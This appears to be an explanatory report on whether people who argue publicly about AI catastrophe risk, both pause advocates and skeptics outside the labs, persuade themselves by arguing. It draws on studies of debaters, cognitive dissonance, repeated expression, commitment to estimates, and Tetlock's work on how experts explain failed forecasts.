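# Self-persuasion among AI risk advocates and AI risk skeptics outside the labs

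## What is self-persuasion, and who are the outsiders in the AI risk debate?

Self-persuasion is a change in one's own belief or confidence that comes from arguing for a position and not from new evidence. For example, a student assigned a side he dislikes in a debate may persuade himself and end up half agreeing with it. Researchers have studied the effect since the 1950s, mostly in laboratories. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, also found it among experienced competitive debaters.

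No study has measured self-persuasion in the people who argue in public about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. It would matter in this debate because so much of the argument relies on testimony. Most listeners cannot check the technical claims, so they consider who is speaking and what the speaker stands to gain. An insider works for a company building frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and has obvious things to gain. An outsider does not work for such a company, but may have done so in the past and may have other interests.

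### The discount on insiders

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, with a post on X. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added that this was not a marketing stunt. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He did still hold equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

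In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argued that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors pay more for a technology they think is powerful enough to end civilisation. He counted Coxon's warning as part of the pitch, "intentional or not". In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) used the word "criti-hype" for self-criticism so exaggerated that it works as promotion.

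Likelihood ratios explain this discount. A statement's likelihood ratio is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it determines how far the statement should move a listener. If lab employees would talk of extinction whether or not the danger were real, the ratio is close to one and the listener learns almost nothing. Coxon offered his forfeited shares as a reason to think that he, at least, would not have talked of extinction if the danger were not real.

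People who discount what insiders say about AI risk turn to outsiders instead. SMC Spain, which supplies journalists with scientific expertise, asked three leading figures in Spanish AI whether financial interests lay behind the calls to slow development (*Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative*, 2026). The news site Zeteo commissioned an essay from each side. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, argued that the threat is real. The next day Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, replied that readers should not treat the industry as the most trustworthy source on where its technology is heading.

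Neither Nate Soares nor Paris Marx works for an AI company, but both had taken a side long before Zeteo contacted them. Soares co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Marx hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. Those titles would make it awkward for either man to change his mind. Public commitment here means having stated a position under one's own name where others can hold one to it. A speaker can be strongly committed in this sense without owning shares in an AI company.

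Leaving a company removes the pressure to protect its business, but other pressures remain. Geoffrey Hinton, the most cited researcher in the field, retired from Google in 2023 so he could discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, as he explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic, readers pressed him about his equity. One of them recalled an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing probably distorts a person's judgement more than owning shares does, and added that this applies to AI pessimists too.

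### Five explanations of one record

A firm public record is not itself a sign of self-persuasion. For example, a hypothetical commentator named Dana publishes a newspaper column in 2023 that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and she repeats the figure in forty talks over the next three years. In 2025 a system she had called dangerous goes on sale and nothing terrible happens. She replies that she was right but early, and in 2026 she still puts the chance at 50%.

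At least five histories would leave exactly this record behind.

| Explanation | Private estimate before the column | Private estimate in 2026 | Why she keeps saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-persuasion | 20% | 50% | Building and repeating the case raised her own estimate |
| Good evidence | 20% | 50% | Test results convinced her, and would have done so had she never spoken |
| Selection | 50% | 50% | The newspaper wanted someone who already thought so |
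| Speaking for effect | 20% | 20% | A lower figure would not get her invited back |
| Ordinary stubbornness | 50% | 50% | She rarely revises any opinion, including those she has never argued in public |

Selection means that the people who choose to defend a view in public are those who already hold it strongly. It is probably the easiest explanation in the table to forget. If everyone who privately puts the risk at 5% stays out of the debate, it fills with people who were confident before they joined. Real cases will also combine explanations. For example, a commentator may begin by overstating for effect and come to believe the overstatement. One way this can happen is through audience capture, in which a commentator drifts toward what followers, subscribers or donors reward.

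The first two rows are hard to tell apart because even Dana's private estimates are the same in both. Someone who could read her diary would still have to work out what moved her, and Dana might not know herself.

Her 2025 reply, "right but early", is a belief-system defence, a way of explaining a failed prediction that leaves the underlying view intact. Such a defence can be correct, since a true warning may come too soon. An observer can fairly record that she did not count the event against her view, and whether she had said beforehand what would count against it.

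The same five histories apply equally to a skeptic. Dana's figure would be 1% instead of 50%, the system would cause a serious accident instead of none, and she would call the accident a one-off.

People often say that a commentator like Dana has hardened. This can mean that she has become more extreme, more confident, or less responsive to contrary evidence, and any of these can happen without the others. The figure Dana gives in public never changed, so her public position did not become more extreme, though she may have become harder to persuade. Hardening also describes an outcome without explaining its cause. A person who has seen a run of good evidence for her view ought to become more confident in it.

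### Who the outsiders are

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) separate two disputes that commentators tend to conflate. The first is whether AI will transform society at all. The second, which arises only for people who think it will, is whether the transformation will help or harm. Fisher and Severini argue that the first dispute depends less on technical knowledge than on assumptions about history and how technologies develop. If they are right, evidence will be slow to correct mistaken views, and arguing a position may do more to persuade the person arguing it. That last step is an inference that no one has tested on AI commentators.

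Pause campaigners organise or speak publicly in favour of halting development of the most capable AI systems. Laiba Rehman volunteers for PauseAI, a group that wants to stop work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks, until effective regulation is in place. She believes AI could bring about human extinction within two years, according to Huck's profile of her in *The people fighting back against an AI future*. She has put her astrophysics degree on hold, handed out leaflets, given public presentations and helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. According to the magazine, she was convinced before she began campaigning. Pause campaigners also include Senator Bernie Sanders, who in September 2026 called for an immediate global pause and announced a bill to go with it.

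A second group consists of commentators with a high p(doom), the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and wrote his book with its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he said yes when a podcast host asked whether he put the chance that humans would be gone in ten years above 50%. Some people inside the labs also give high figures, such as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

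Such numbers are easy to compare wrongly. Soares's answer on the podcast was an unconditional estimate for the next ten years. In the Zeteo essay he claimed that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. A person could hold that conditional view unchanged for years while revising their ten-year estimate in response to the news. To tell whether Soares has grown more extreme, one has to compare his answers to the same question at different times.

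The other side has two kinds of skeptic. A capability skeptic holds that current AI methods do much less, or will progress much less, than is claimed. A risk skeptic holds that even very capable AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is the best-known capability skeptic. He believes generative AI is too flawed to be transformative, according to The Star's profile *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). Still, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it looked like a genuine advance, though he denied that its success on a well-known reasoning test proved it to be AGI. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport is blunter. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he treats the idea of AI that rapidly improves itself as an old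 Silicon Valley trope that lets people avoid the technical details.

The journalist Carl Franzen is a mild risk skeptic. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using it to oppress and kill one another. The investor Marc Andreessen is a fiercer skeptic, whom Fisher and Severini quote dismissing the pessimists as "naive ideologues" or self-interested opportunists. Andreessen is an outsider under the definition above because he does not work for a frontier lab, but he is also an influential AI investor, so readers can infer little about a speaker's interests from the word "outsider".

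The two kinds of skepticism are independent. Andreessen expects great things of AI and little danger, while Marcus doubts that current methods will deliver what their makers promise but still thinks they are dangerous. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) conceded that the labs may exaggerate, but argued that the risks are real and the companies have no serious plan for them. These views are consistent, since an unreliable system can do a great deal of damage once people connect it to something important, partly because it is unreliable. Newport reasons similarly when he calls the OpenAI experiments behind that summer's hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face reckless.

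People who are skeptical about AI's capabilities can still want it regulated. Marcus told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In October 2026, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026), he was still arguing that self-regulation was not enough and that people would die. He opposed the Sanders bill because it would permanently ban research into superhuman AI, but he allowed in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary. These positions put a leading skeptic closer to PauseAI than to Andreessen on policy. His claims about harm and about capability should therefore be assessed separately, since sounding more alarmed about harm than he did a few years ago would not be a retreat from what he has said about capability.

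### What could show self-persuasion

The best evidence for self-persuasion comes from randomly assigning people to a side. People usually pick a side because of their views, and being on that side may then change their views, so an observer can't tell which influenced the other. Schwardmann and colleagues avoided this problem by studying debating tournaments that randomly assign speakers a side 15 minutes before the speeches and forbid research on the topic. If the two sides then differ on average in what they believe, neither prior conviction nor better access to the facts can explain the difference.

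A record of someone's beliefs before and after a commitment is weaker evidence but still useful. In Dana's case, it would rule out several rows. If her estimate was already 50% before she wrote the column, writing it did not cause that estimate. If her private estimate in 2026 is 20%, she is speaking for effect. A rise from 20% to 50% could be explained by self-persuasion or by good evidence. Distinguishing between them would require a comparison group of people who started with the same estimate, saw the same evidence over the same years and kept quiet.

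A third kind of evidence is a gap between a person's private and public forecasts. A gap alone shows only that the person's public statements are stronger than their beliefs. It begins to suggest self-persuasion if the private forecast later moves toward the public one although nothing relevant has happened in the world. Forecasting tournaments can supply the private forecasts because they collect dated probabilities that nobody has to defend in public. Organisers can compare specialists with superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. They can also ask both groups for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Naming a crux in advance makes it harder for people to claim afterwards that they were right but early.

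Almost none of this evidence exists for named AI commentators. Nobody randomly assigned Soares to argue that AI is dangerous and Marx to argue against it, and no researcher recorded Marcus's private estimates before he first spoke publicly. We have only their dated public statements and, occasionally, conduct to compare with them.

Soares told the podcast host that he had paid nothing into his pension account for ten years and does not save for retirement. This conduct counts somewhat against the idea that he says more than he believes, although it is self-reported and people skip pension payments for many reasons. It does not help to choose among the other four explanations. If his reason was the same at the start of those ten years, he held the view strongly well before the 2025 book, so writing the book cannot have created it. But he had already taken a side before those ten years began,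 having left Google for MIRI in 2014.

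## Does arguing for a position change what the arguer believes?

People who are randomly assigned a side to argue come to believe it a little more. The clearest evidence is a study of debating tournaments by Schwardmann and colleagues, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022. AI commentators, however, choose their own side and may defend it for years. The evidence about that situation is older and weaker, and mostly concerns students who repeated or wrote down opinions they already had.

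### Debaters with a randomly assigned side

Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The debaters filled in one survey at the start of the tournament, before they knew any of the 19 motions. In each round they filled in another after 15 minutes of preparation, and usually one more right after the hour-long debate.

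One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey thought the border-free Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country, which would help the proposing side if true. They also estimated the probability that teams on the proposing side would come first in at least half of the parallel debates on the same motion, excluding their own, so this measured confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Finally, they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement.

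A debater might claim to believe his own side simply to stay in role. To discourage this, the researchers paid for accuracy. Each probability earned a lottery ticket whose chance of winning was

1 − (R − r/100)²

where r is the stated probability in percent, and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Under this rule people do best by reporting what they really think. For example, a debater who privately thinks a claim is 50% likely has a 75% chance of winning if he says so. If he reports 80% out of loyalty to his side, his chance falls to 66%.

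The two sides held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament, but fifteen minutes of preparing a speech made those beliefs diverge.

| What the researchers measured | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the proposing side (0 to 100) | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that the proposing side wins in other rooms (0 to 100) | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
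| Donation to the charity on the proposing side (nine steps) | 0.10 of a step, too small to tell from zero | 0.20 of a step |

The post-debate confidence figure comes only from the online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 points before the debate, so debating changed it little. All these figures are gaps between the two sides, which moved about equally, so on questions of fact the average debater moved only three or four points toward the side he was arguing.

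The hour of debate did not bring the two sides back together, even though debaters in the online tournaments could list more arguments for the opposing side after it (3.5 on average) than before it (2.8). The political gap, however, shrank. Left-leaning and right-leaning debaters differed by 4.6 points on the facts before the debates and by only 1.4 afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this happened because many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so nobody had to defend the political gap. About 80% of the gap between the two debating sides, which debaters did have to defend, was still there the next day.

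Paying more for accuracy made no clear difference either. At the online tournaments, the researchers varied the prize between 5 and 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. If the debaters had only been pretending to believe their side, a prize ten times larger should have led more of them to report what they really believed. The adjudicators, who answered the same questions without having a side, had a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with 65 or 66% for the debaters.

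Debaters with more than the median years of experience shifted their factual beliefs less than half as much as newer debaters did, but their confidence shifted by the same amount. People in this community also had the bias despite knowing about it. The adjudicators, many of them veterans, predicted the effect and slightly overestimated its size.

Debaters' beliefs shifted partly because they thought of more arguments for their own side and didn't allow for having looked harder on that side. On average, they produced almost one extra argument in their own favour. The researchers estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. The shift in factual beliefs also varied by topic. It was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, but on some motions it was absent or ran the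 other way. The average over 19 motions is therefore a poor guide to any single subject, including AI.

Laboratory researchers have usually reported much larger effects than the tournament's. Averaged over its three measures, the tournament effect was 0.18 standard deviations, about 21% of the average in the seven laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues could compare with it. They suspect the laboratory effects are larger because researchers choose unusually divisive topics and journals prefer to publish large effects. Another team exactly repeated one of the seven studies, a mock legal dispute, and found about half the original effect. The tournament figure is probably the safer starting point for estimating the effect on people who argue often and in public.

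### Dissonance and the $1 lie

A different explanation, which long predates surveys of debaters, is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's thoughts conflict with each other or with one's actions. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people try to get rid of this discomfort, and that when they can't take back what they did, they may change what they think.

In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task and then persuade someone else that it was enjoyable. Some students were paid $1 for this and others $20. According to the summary by Schwardmann and colleagues, the students paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting, on a scale from −5 to 5, than a comparison group who received nothing. The students paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points more interesting. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so those students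 could go on thinking the task was dull. Students who had lied for $1 lacked such a reason and could feel better by deciding the task had been fairly interesting.

Later researchers varied choice instead of payment. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, reminding some that they could refuse and telling the others to write it. They expected students to change their minds more if they felt free to refuse, because then they couldn't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. For decades this was the standard way to study dissonance.

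Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on a much larger scale. They recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries and analysed the answers of 3,822. Nearly all the laboratories told students that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. One group spent up to five minutes writing arguments for the rise after a reminder that they could refuse. A second group wrote the same kind of essay because the experimenter told them to. A third group could refuse but had the neutral task of suggesting other policies for the university to examine.

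Being free to refuse made no difference to students' support for higher fees. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 meant strong support, students who could refuse averaged 2.60 and those told to write averaged 2.66. Students given the neutral task averaged 2.14. Writing the arguments therefore raised support by a small amount, 0.26 standard deviations, and the typical essay writer still firmly opposed higher fees.

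Most of the students had also given their opinion at least a week earlier. Among them, support rose by 1.00 point in the group that freely wrote for higher fees and by 0.47 points in the neutral group, so almost half of the apparent change would have happened without any arguing.

Supporters of dissonance theory replied that the students under instruction had not felt very constrained, since they rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 out of 9, compared with 6.5 in the group that the experimenter had reminded. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that this is a reason for caution and that one failed replication does not refute the theory. But they found nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though their "low choice" groups had felt even freer. They also point out that none of the earlier experiments averaged more than 70 people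 per group, and most averaged fewer than 25, while the replication had more than 1,200. Very small experiments often miss real effects, and published ones tend to exaggerate them.

It remains unclear why writing the essay had any effect. The students who argued for higher fees felt more conflicted than the neutral group, as dissonance theory predicts. However, the most conflicted among them were the least favourable to higher fees, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort changed people's minds. They still think inconsistency may play a role, but they also allow for a simpler explanation, that students who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for something find some of them convincing.

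The simpler explanation matters more for AI commentators. Someone who says only what she believes has no lie to justify, so the dissonance of the 1959 experiment would not affect her. Thinking up arguments could still affect her, because that effect doesn't require her to have disagreed with the position. The 1959 result also suggests that unpaid activists would convince themselves more than well-paid employees do, but Vaidis and colleagues did not test this because they varied choice, not pay.

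### Repeating a view one already holds

Most public commentators probably agreed with their own arguments from the start, as the PauseAI volunteer Laiba Rehman did. An experiment closer to their situation would have people state their real opinion repeatedly and then check whether it had become more extreme.

In *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) tested whether expressing an attitude repeatedly makes it more extreme. They gave 150 students at the University of Colorado questionnaires on 15 issues, including nuclear power, abortion rights and capital punishment. In the first questionnaire, each student responded to some issues once, some three times, some five times and others not at all. Half the students answered on a nine-point scale, while the other half only circled one of two words, such as "good" or "bad". Everyone then rated the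 issues on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support", and the researchers measured how far each answer was from the midpoint.

Across all the students, repetition had no reliable effect (p = .12, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend this strong about 12% of the time). Students who had only circled words gave more extreme ratings to the issues they had encountered more often, while students who had used the nine-point scale did not, though the evidence for this difference is borderline (p = .08). Downing and colleagues had expected the difference because they thought people who had already given a number might remember it and give roughly the same one again. In a second experiment, students stated their opinions aloud in their own words, and repetition again made the opinions more extreme.

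If this carries over to the AI debate, a commentator who has given her p(doom) as "50%" in forty talks should drift less than one who has said forty times that AI is dangerous, or that it is overhyped, without giving a figure. She can easily remember the number, so it might stay the same even as her feelings about the subject grow stronger. Nobody has tested this on AI commentators, and the experiment behind it is too weak to support more than a guess.

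Campaigners also spend time with people who agree with them. More than 200 studies have found that when like-minded people discuss an issue, their opinions become more extreme. The usual explanations are that they hear new arguments for their side and that they want to match or outdo the group. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, suspected that people are also influenced by what they themselves say. Speaking and listening normally happen together, so the researchers had to find a way to separate the two.

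The researchers formed 35 groups of four students who broadly agreed on five political issues. Each student had 15 one-minute meetings with the others, speaking for half of each meeting and listening for the other half. Who spoke about which issue followed a fixed schedule. One student might speak about military spending six times and hear about it only twice, while another might do roughly the reverse. The schedule also included a sixth issue on which the students disagreed, because people in a trial run had noticed that they agreed about everything and stopped taking the exercise seriously.

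Students became more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often, and the schedule ensured that this wasn't just because they had heard more about those issues. The effect was stronger in groups whose members reused each other's arguments. Brauer and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by telling some groups to borrow arguments and others to avoid doing so, and speaking had a larger effect in the groups that borrowed. A pause campaigner whose fellow volunteers repeat her points is in a similar position, as is a skeptic whose podcast guests repeat his.

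However, a more extreme answer may reflect greater confidence rather than a more extreme opinion. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, considered whether people find rating scales ambiguous and use them to express how sure they are. A student who has said six times that she favours a smaller military budget may feel surer of it and circle a number nearer the end of the scale, without wanting a larger cut.

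### Committing to an estimate

A single statement may be enough to make people less responsive to contrary evidence. In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) asked 54 students in Bonn to estimate the number of peas in a bowl. There were 3,000, and students could earn up to 10 euros for a close estimate. Twenty-eight students wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded. They then received a sheet with the average estimate of an earlier group, 2,615, and a note that such averages are often fairly accurate. They could revise their estimates, and only the final one counted for payment. The other 26 students looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing down until they had read the sheet.

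About 28% of the students who had committed themselves finished within 300 peas of the earlier group's average, compared with 54% of the others. Their final answers were also 512 peas further from the truth on average. For 23 of the 28, copying the number on the sheet would have been at least as good as keeping their first guess. The experiment was small, and one of the two tests of how far students ended up from the number on the sheet falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, also report that writing down an initial estimate makes final beliefs substantially less accurate.

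The economists explained this differently in the two papers. In 2011 they emphasised that people want to look consistent because others take consistency as a sign of competence. By 2018 they thought an internal desire to act consistently explained the results well. If that desire is the main cause, a commentator who wrote her estimate in a private diary would also be slow to revise it. If appearances matter more, the reluctance to revise would come mostly from publishing the estimate, and should grow with the size of the audience.

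In another of the 2011 experiments, having an audience made people more consistent. Falk and Zimmermann asked students to estimate how often the letter "e" appeared in two texts, after telling them that the true number was the same in both. Some students knew that another participant would see the difference between their two answers and use it to choose someone for a further paid task. Their answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 among students without this audience. Three quarters of those choosing picked the more consistent candidate.

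Without an audience, this would have been a sensible way to choose, since the more consistent students were also more accurate. Once students knew that consistency would win them the job, it no longer indicated accuracy. Some may have repeated their first answer without believing it, which would be speaking for effect rather than self-persuasion. The pea experiment is better evidence about belief, because students who stuck to a bad number lost money.

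Even a casual answer can influence what people do later. In a further experiment, Falk and Zimmermann asked some students in a survey how much of a hypothetical 15 euros they would give to charity. Their average answer was 4.27 euros. When they then had a real 15 euros to divide, about two thirds gave exactly the amount they had named, and the average gift was 5.38 euros. Students who had not been asked the question gave 7.63 euros on average. The experiment concerned generosity, not belief, but a podcast guest who is asked for a p(doom) on the spot may give an offhand number and later feel obliged to stick to it.

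Evidence about AI also arrives a little at a time, with each model release or accident. Jonas et al. (2001), in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, found that people who have made a preliminary decision prefer information that supports it, and that this preference is stronger when they see the information piece by piece than when they see it all at once. Jonas et al. attribute the difference to commitment, because people who receive information in sequence keep returning to their decision. A commentator who reacts to each week's news may therefore find it harder to notice a mistake than one who reviews the whole year's news at once.

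### From a tournament to a career

The people in these experiments were mostly students who argued for minutes or hours about issues in which they had little at stake. The debaters cared a great deal about winning, but they often had to argue the opposite side in the next round. The participants had no published books or donors, and nobody would remind them of their arguments three years later.

Like the debaters, commentators probably look harder for arguments on their own side. They have more opportunity to do so, since the debaters could not research their motions and a columnist can spend all week looking for supporting cases. Knowing the subject well might protect her from bias on points of fact, as experience partly protected the debaters, but I would not expect it to keep her from becoming too confident that her side has the better case.

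Outsiders may also neglect later information, because they too state estimates and then receive news. This neglect would be much harder to detect in them. The students with the peas had a clearly useful number, and anyone could see whether they had used it, but no such number exists for the chance of an AI catastrophe. A commentator who dismisses a new result may be neglecting evidence or may have judged correctly that it is weak. None of the experiments ran long enough for anyone's forecast to fail, so they provide little evidence about how committed experts behave when that happens.

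The size of the effect in debaters can't simply be applied to public commentators. If the imaginary columnist Dana moved from 20% to 50%, she moved about eight times as far as the average debater did on questions of fact. But she did so over three years and forty talks, and nobody has measured whether the effect of arguing builds up over such a period or soon levels off. The debaters' beliefs moved during the first 15 minutes of preparation and hardly moved further in the hour of debate, which suggests that the effect levels off. However, they spent most of that hour listening to other speakers, half of them opponents, while a commentator who talks mainly to her own supporters hears much less opposition that could limit the change in her beliefs.

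## What do publicly committed people do when events go against them?

Committed people usually explain a failure in a way that leaves most of their view intact. There is much less evidence that failure makes them more convinced. That idea comes mainly from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a flying-saucer group, and archival research published in 2025 has seriously weakened the case for that idea. The best evidence on experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political forecasts for nearly 20 years and catalogued how forecasters explained their errors.

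### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock, who has since worked on forecasts about AI, recruited 284 experts. They ranged from professors to journalists and from Marxists to free-marketeers, according to the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap. He asked them to predict events and waited to see what happened. He could take on such a slow project because he had recently gained tenure, as Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

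Summaries of the study differ on its size. The Long Now Foundation (2007), reporting a talk by Tetlock, gives 28,000 forecasts, while PaperBackSwap gives 82,361. The larger figure is about three times the smaller, probably because experts usually gave separate probabilities to three outcomes, such as a country's debt rising, falling or staying about the same.

The experts did only slightly better than chance, and simple statistical rules beat them. Collins warns against concluding that expertise is worthless, since people without it did worse. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Tetlock examined whether good forecasts depended on the experts' backgrounds, their beliefs or how they reasoned. Qualifications and experience made little difference, but style of reasoning mattered.

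Tetlock's two main types of forecaster were hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, and foxes, who combine several ideas and expect exceptions. The foxes forecast better, and the investment site CXO Advisory, in its chapter summary of Tetlock's book, describes the best forecasters as moderate foxes who tolerate counterarguments and hedge their predictions.

The experts with the biggest media profiles were especially inaccurate. The media prize pundits who are single-mindedly determined to win ideological fights, and Tetlock found that good judgement went with the opposite quality. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that an expert who wants attention should not be diffident.

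This pattern could arise because producers invite people who are already overconfident, or because regular appearances make people overconfident. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does provide some evidence against a third, that famous experts only pretend to be sure, because Tetlock promised his experts anonymity, so a pundit could have given him more cautious forecasts than she gave on television.

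We can learn little from a single miss unless the forecaster gave a probability. In the same interview, Tetlock recalled that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 election, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. All of them favoured the loser, but the first group had given her defeat a 30% chance, while someone at 98% had given it 2%. A reader who had trusted both equally before the election should have favoured the first by 15 to 1 afterwards.

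### Seven ways to explain a miss

Tetlock also examined whether experts who were wrong changed their minds as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, given their own earlier probabilities.

For example, an imaginary economist is 75% sure of her theory of a country's economy in January. She says the currency has an 80% chance of collapsing by December if her theory is right and a 20% chance if a rival theory is right. December passes without a collapse. Her confidence in the theory should then fall to

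(0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.43

or 43%. If she says she is still 70% sure, she has made only about a sixth of the revision that her own numbers require.

Experts in this position often changed their views less than the benchmark required and used what Tetlock called belief-system defences. The table applies these defences to the economist and gives a check for each that works for forecasters on either side.

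| Defence | What the economist says | What an observer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Right but early | "The collapse is still coming." | Does she give a new deadline? |
| It almost happened | "The central bank was days from running out of reserves." | Do independent records show a near miss? |
| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody could have foreseen the foreign loan that saved it." | Should her theory have allowed for a rescue? |
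| The conditions never held | "I said it would collapse if the government kept borrowing, and it stopped." | Did she state the condition in January? |
| The unlikely outcome happened | "I gave it 65%, and the other 35% came up." | How often do her 65% forecasts come true? |
| Nobody can predict such things | "Currencies are too chaotic to forecast." | Has she stopped forecasting them? |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to have warned people than to have kept quiet." | Did she keep her estimate separate from her advice? |

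Any of these replies can be true. The economist's 65% follows from her January numbers, so she would be right to say she had never promised a collapse. She should still lower her confidence in the theory, because a year without a collapse was more likely if the rival theory was true.

Another test is whether a forecaster would use the same argument after a success. If the currency had collapsed, the economist probably would not have mentioned that the central bank almost saved it. Someone who examines near misses only after her failures will overrate her theory, even if every near miss was real.

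The last defence in the table concerns the consequences of errors more than the truth of a belief. Tetlock's example in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* was a person who wrongly predicted that a country had weapons of mass destruction and then argued that overestimating the threat was better than underestimating it. That may be a good reason for having acted on the warning, but it doesn't justify keeping the old estimate.

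Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs typically belong to political or theoretical movements whose members help them produce excuses. He found this habit across the political spectrum, so it probably occurs among both AI pessimists and AI skeptics who have a following.

### Thinking before and after taking a position

Having to answer to other people can improve or worsen someone's thinking, depending on when they do it. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition fees, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. They promised some participants complete confidentiality. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of this second group were told that the other participant was liberal, some that the participant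 was conservative, and some nothing about the participant's views.

Half the participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts and then marked their positions on a rating scale. The other half marked their positions first. Participants who expected a conversation also had to sign their names to their positions.

The researchers then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for how well they dealt with competing considerations. A participant who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. One who felt that some crimes deserved it but worried about executing the innocent scored 3.

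| Whom the participant expected to face | Average score, thoughts written before taking a position | Average score, thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views were unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought most self-critically when they expected to discuss an issue but had not yet taken a position and could not guess what their listener wanted to hear. Once they had signed a position, expecting the same conversation made their thinking more one-sided. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people in the first state of mind try to anticipate reasonable objections, while in the second they "hunker down and raise the defenses".

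Taking a position in private had no such effect, since the scores in the top row are nearly the same. This helps answer whether an estimate in a private diary would bind its author as much as a published one, which the pea-counting experiments left open. On these political issues, at least, people became defensive only if they expected to face someone. Personality mattered less than the researchers had expected. Dogmatic participants had lower scores overall, but they were no more likely than others to become defensive after committing themselves.

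The experiment does not show that participants persuaded themselves. They gave their positions only once, and nobody asked whether five minutes of one-sided thinking had made them more extreme or more confident. Nobody gave them new evidence either, so the experiment didn't test whether they would ignore it. Scores were also low in every group, so even the most self-critical group mostly wrote simple arguments.

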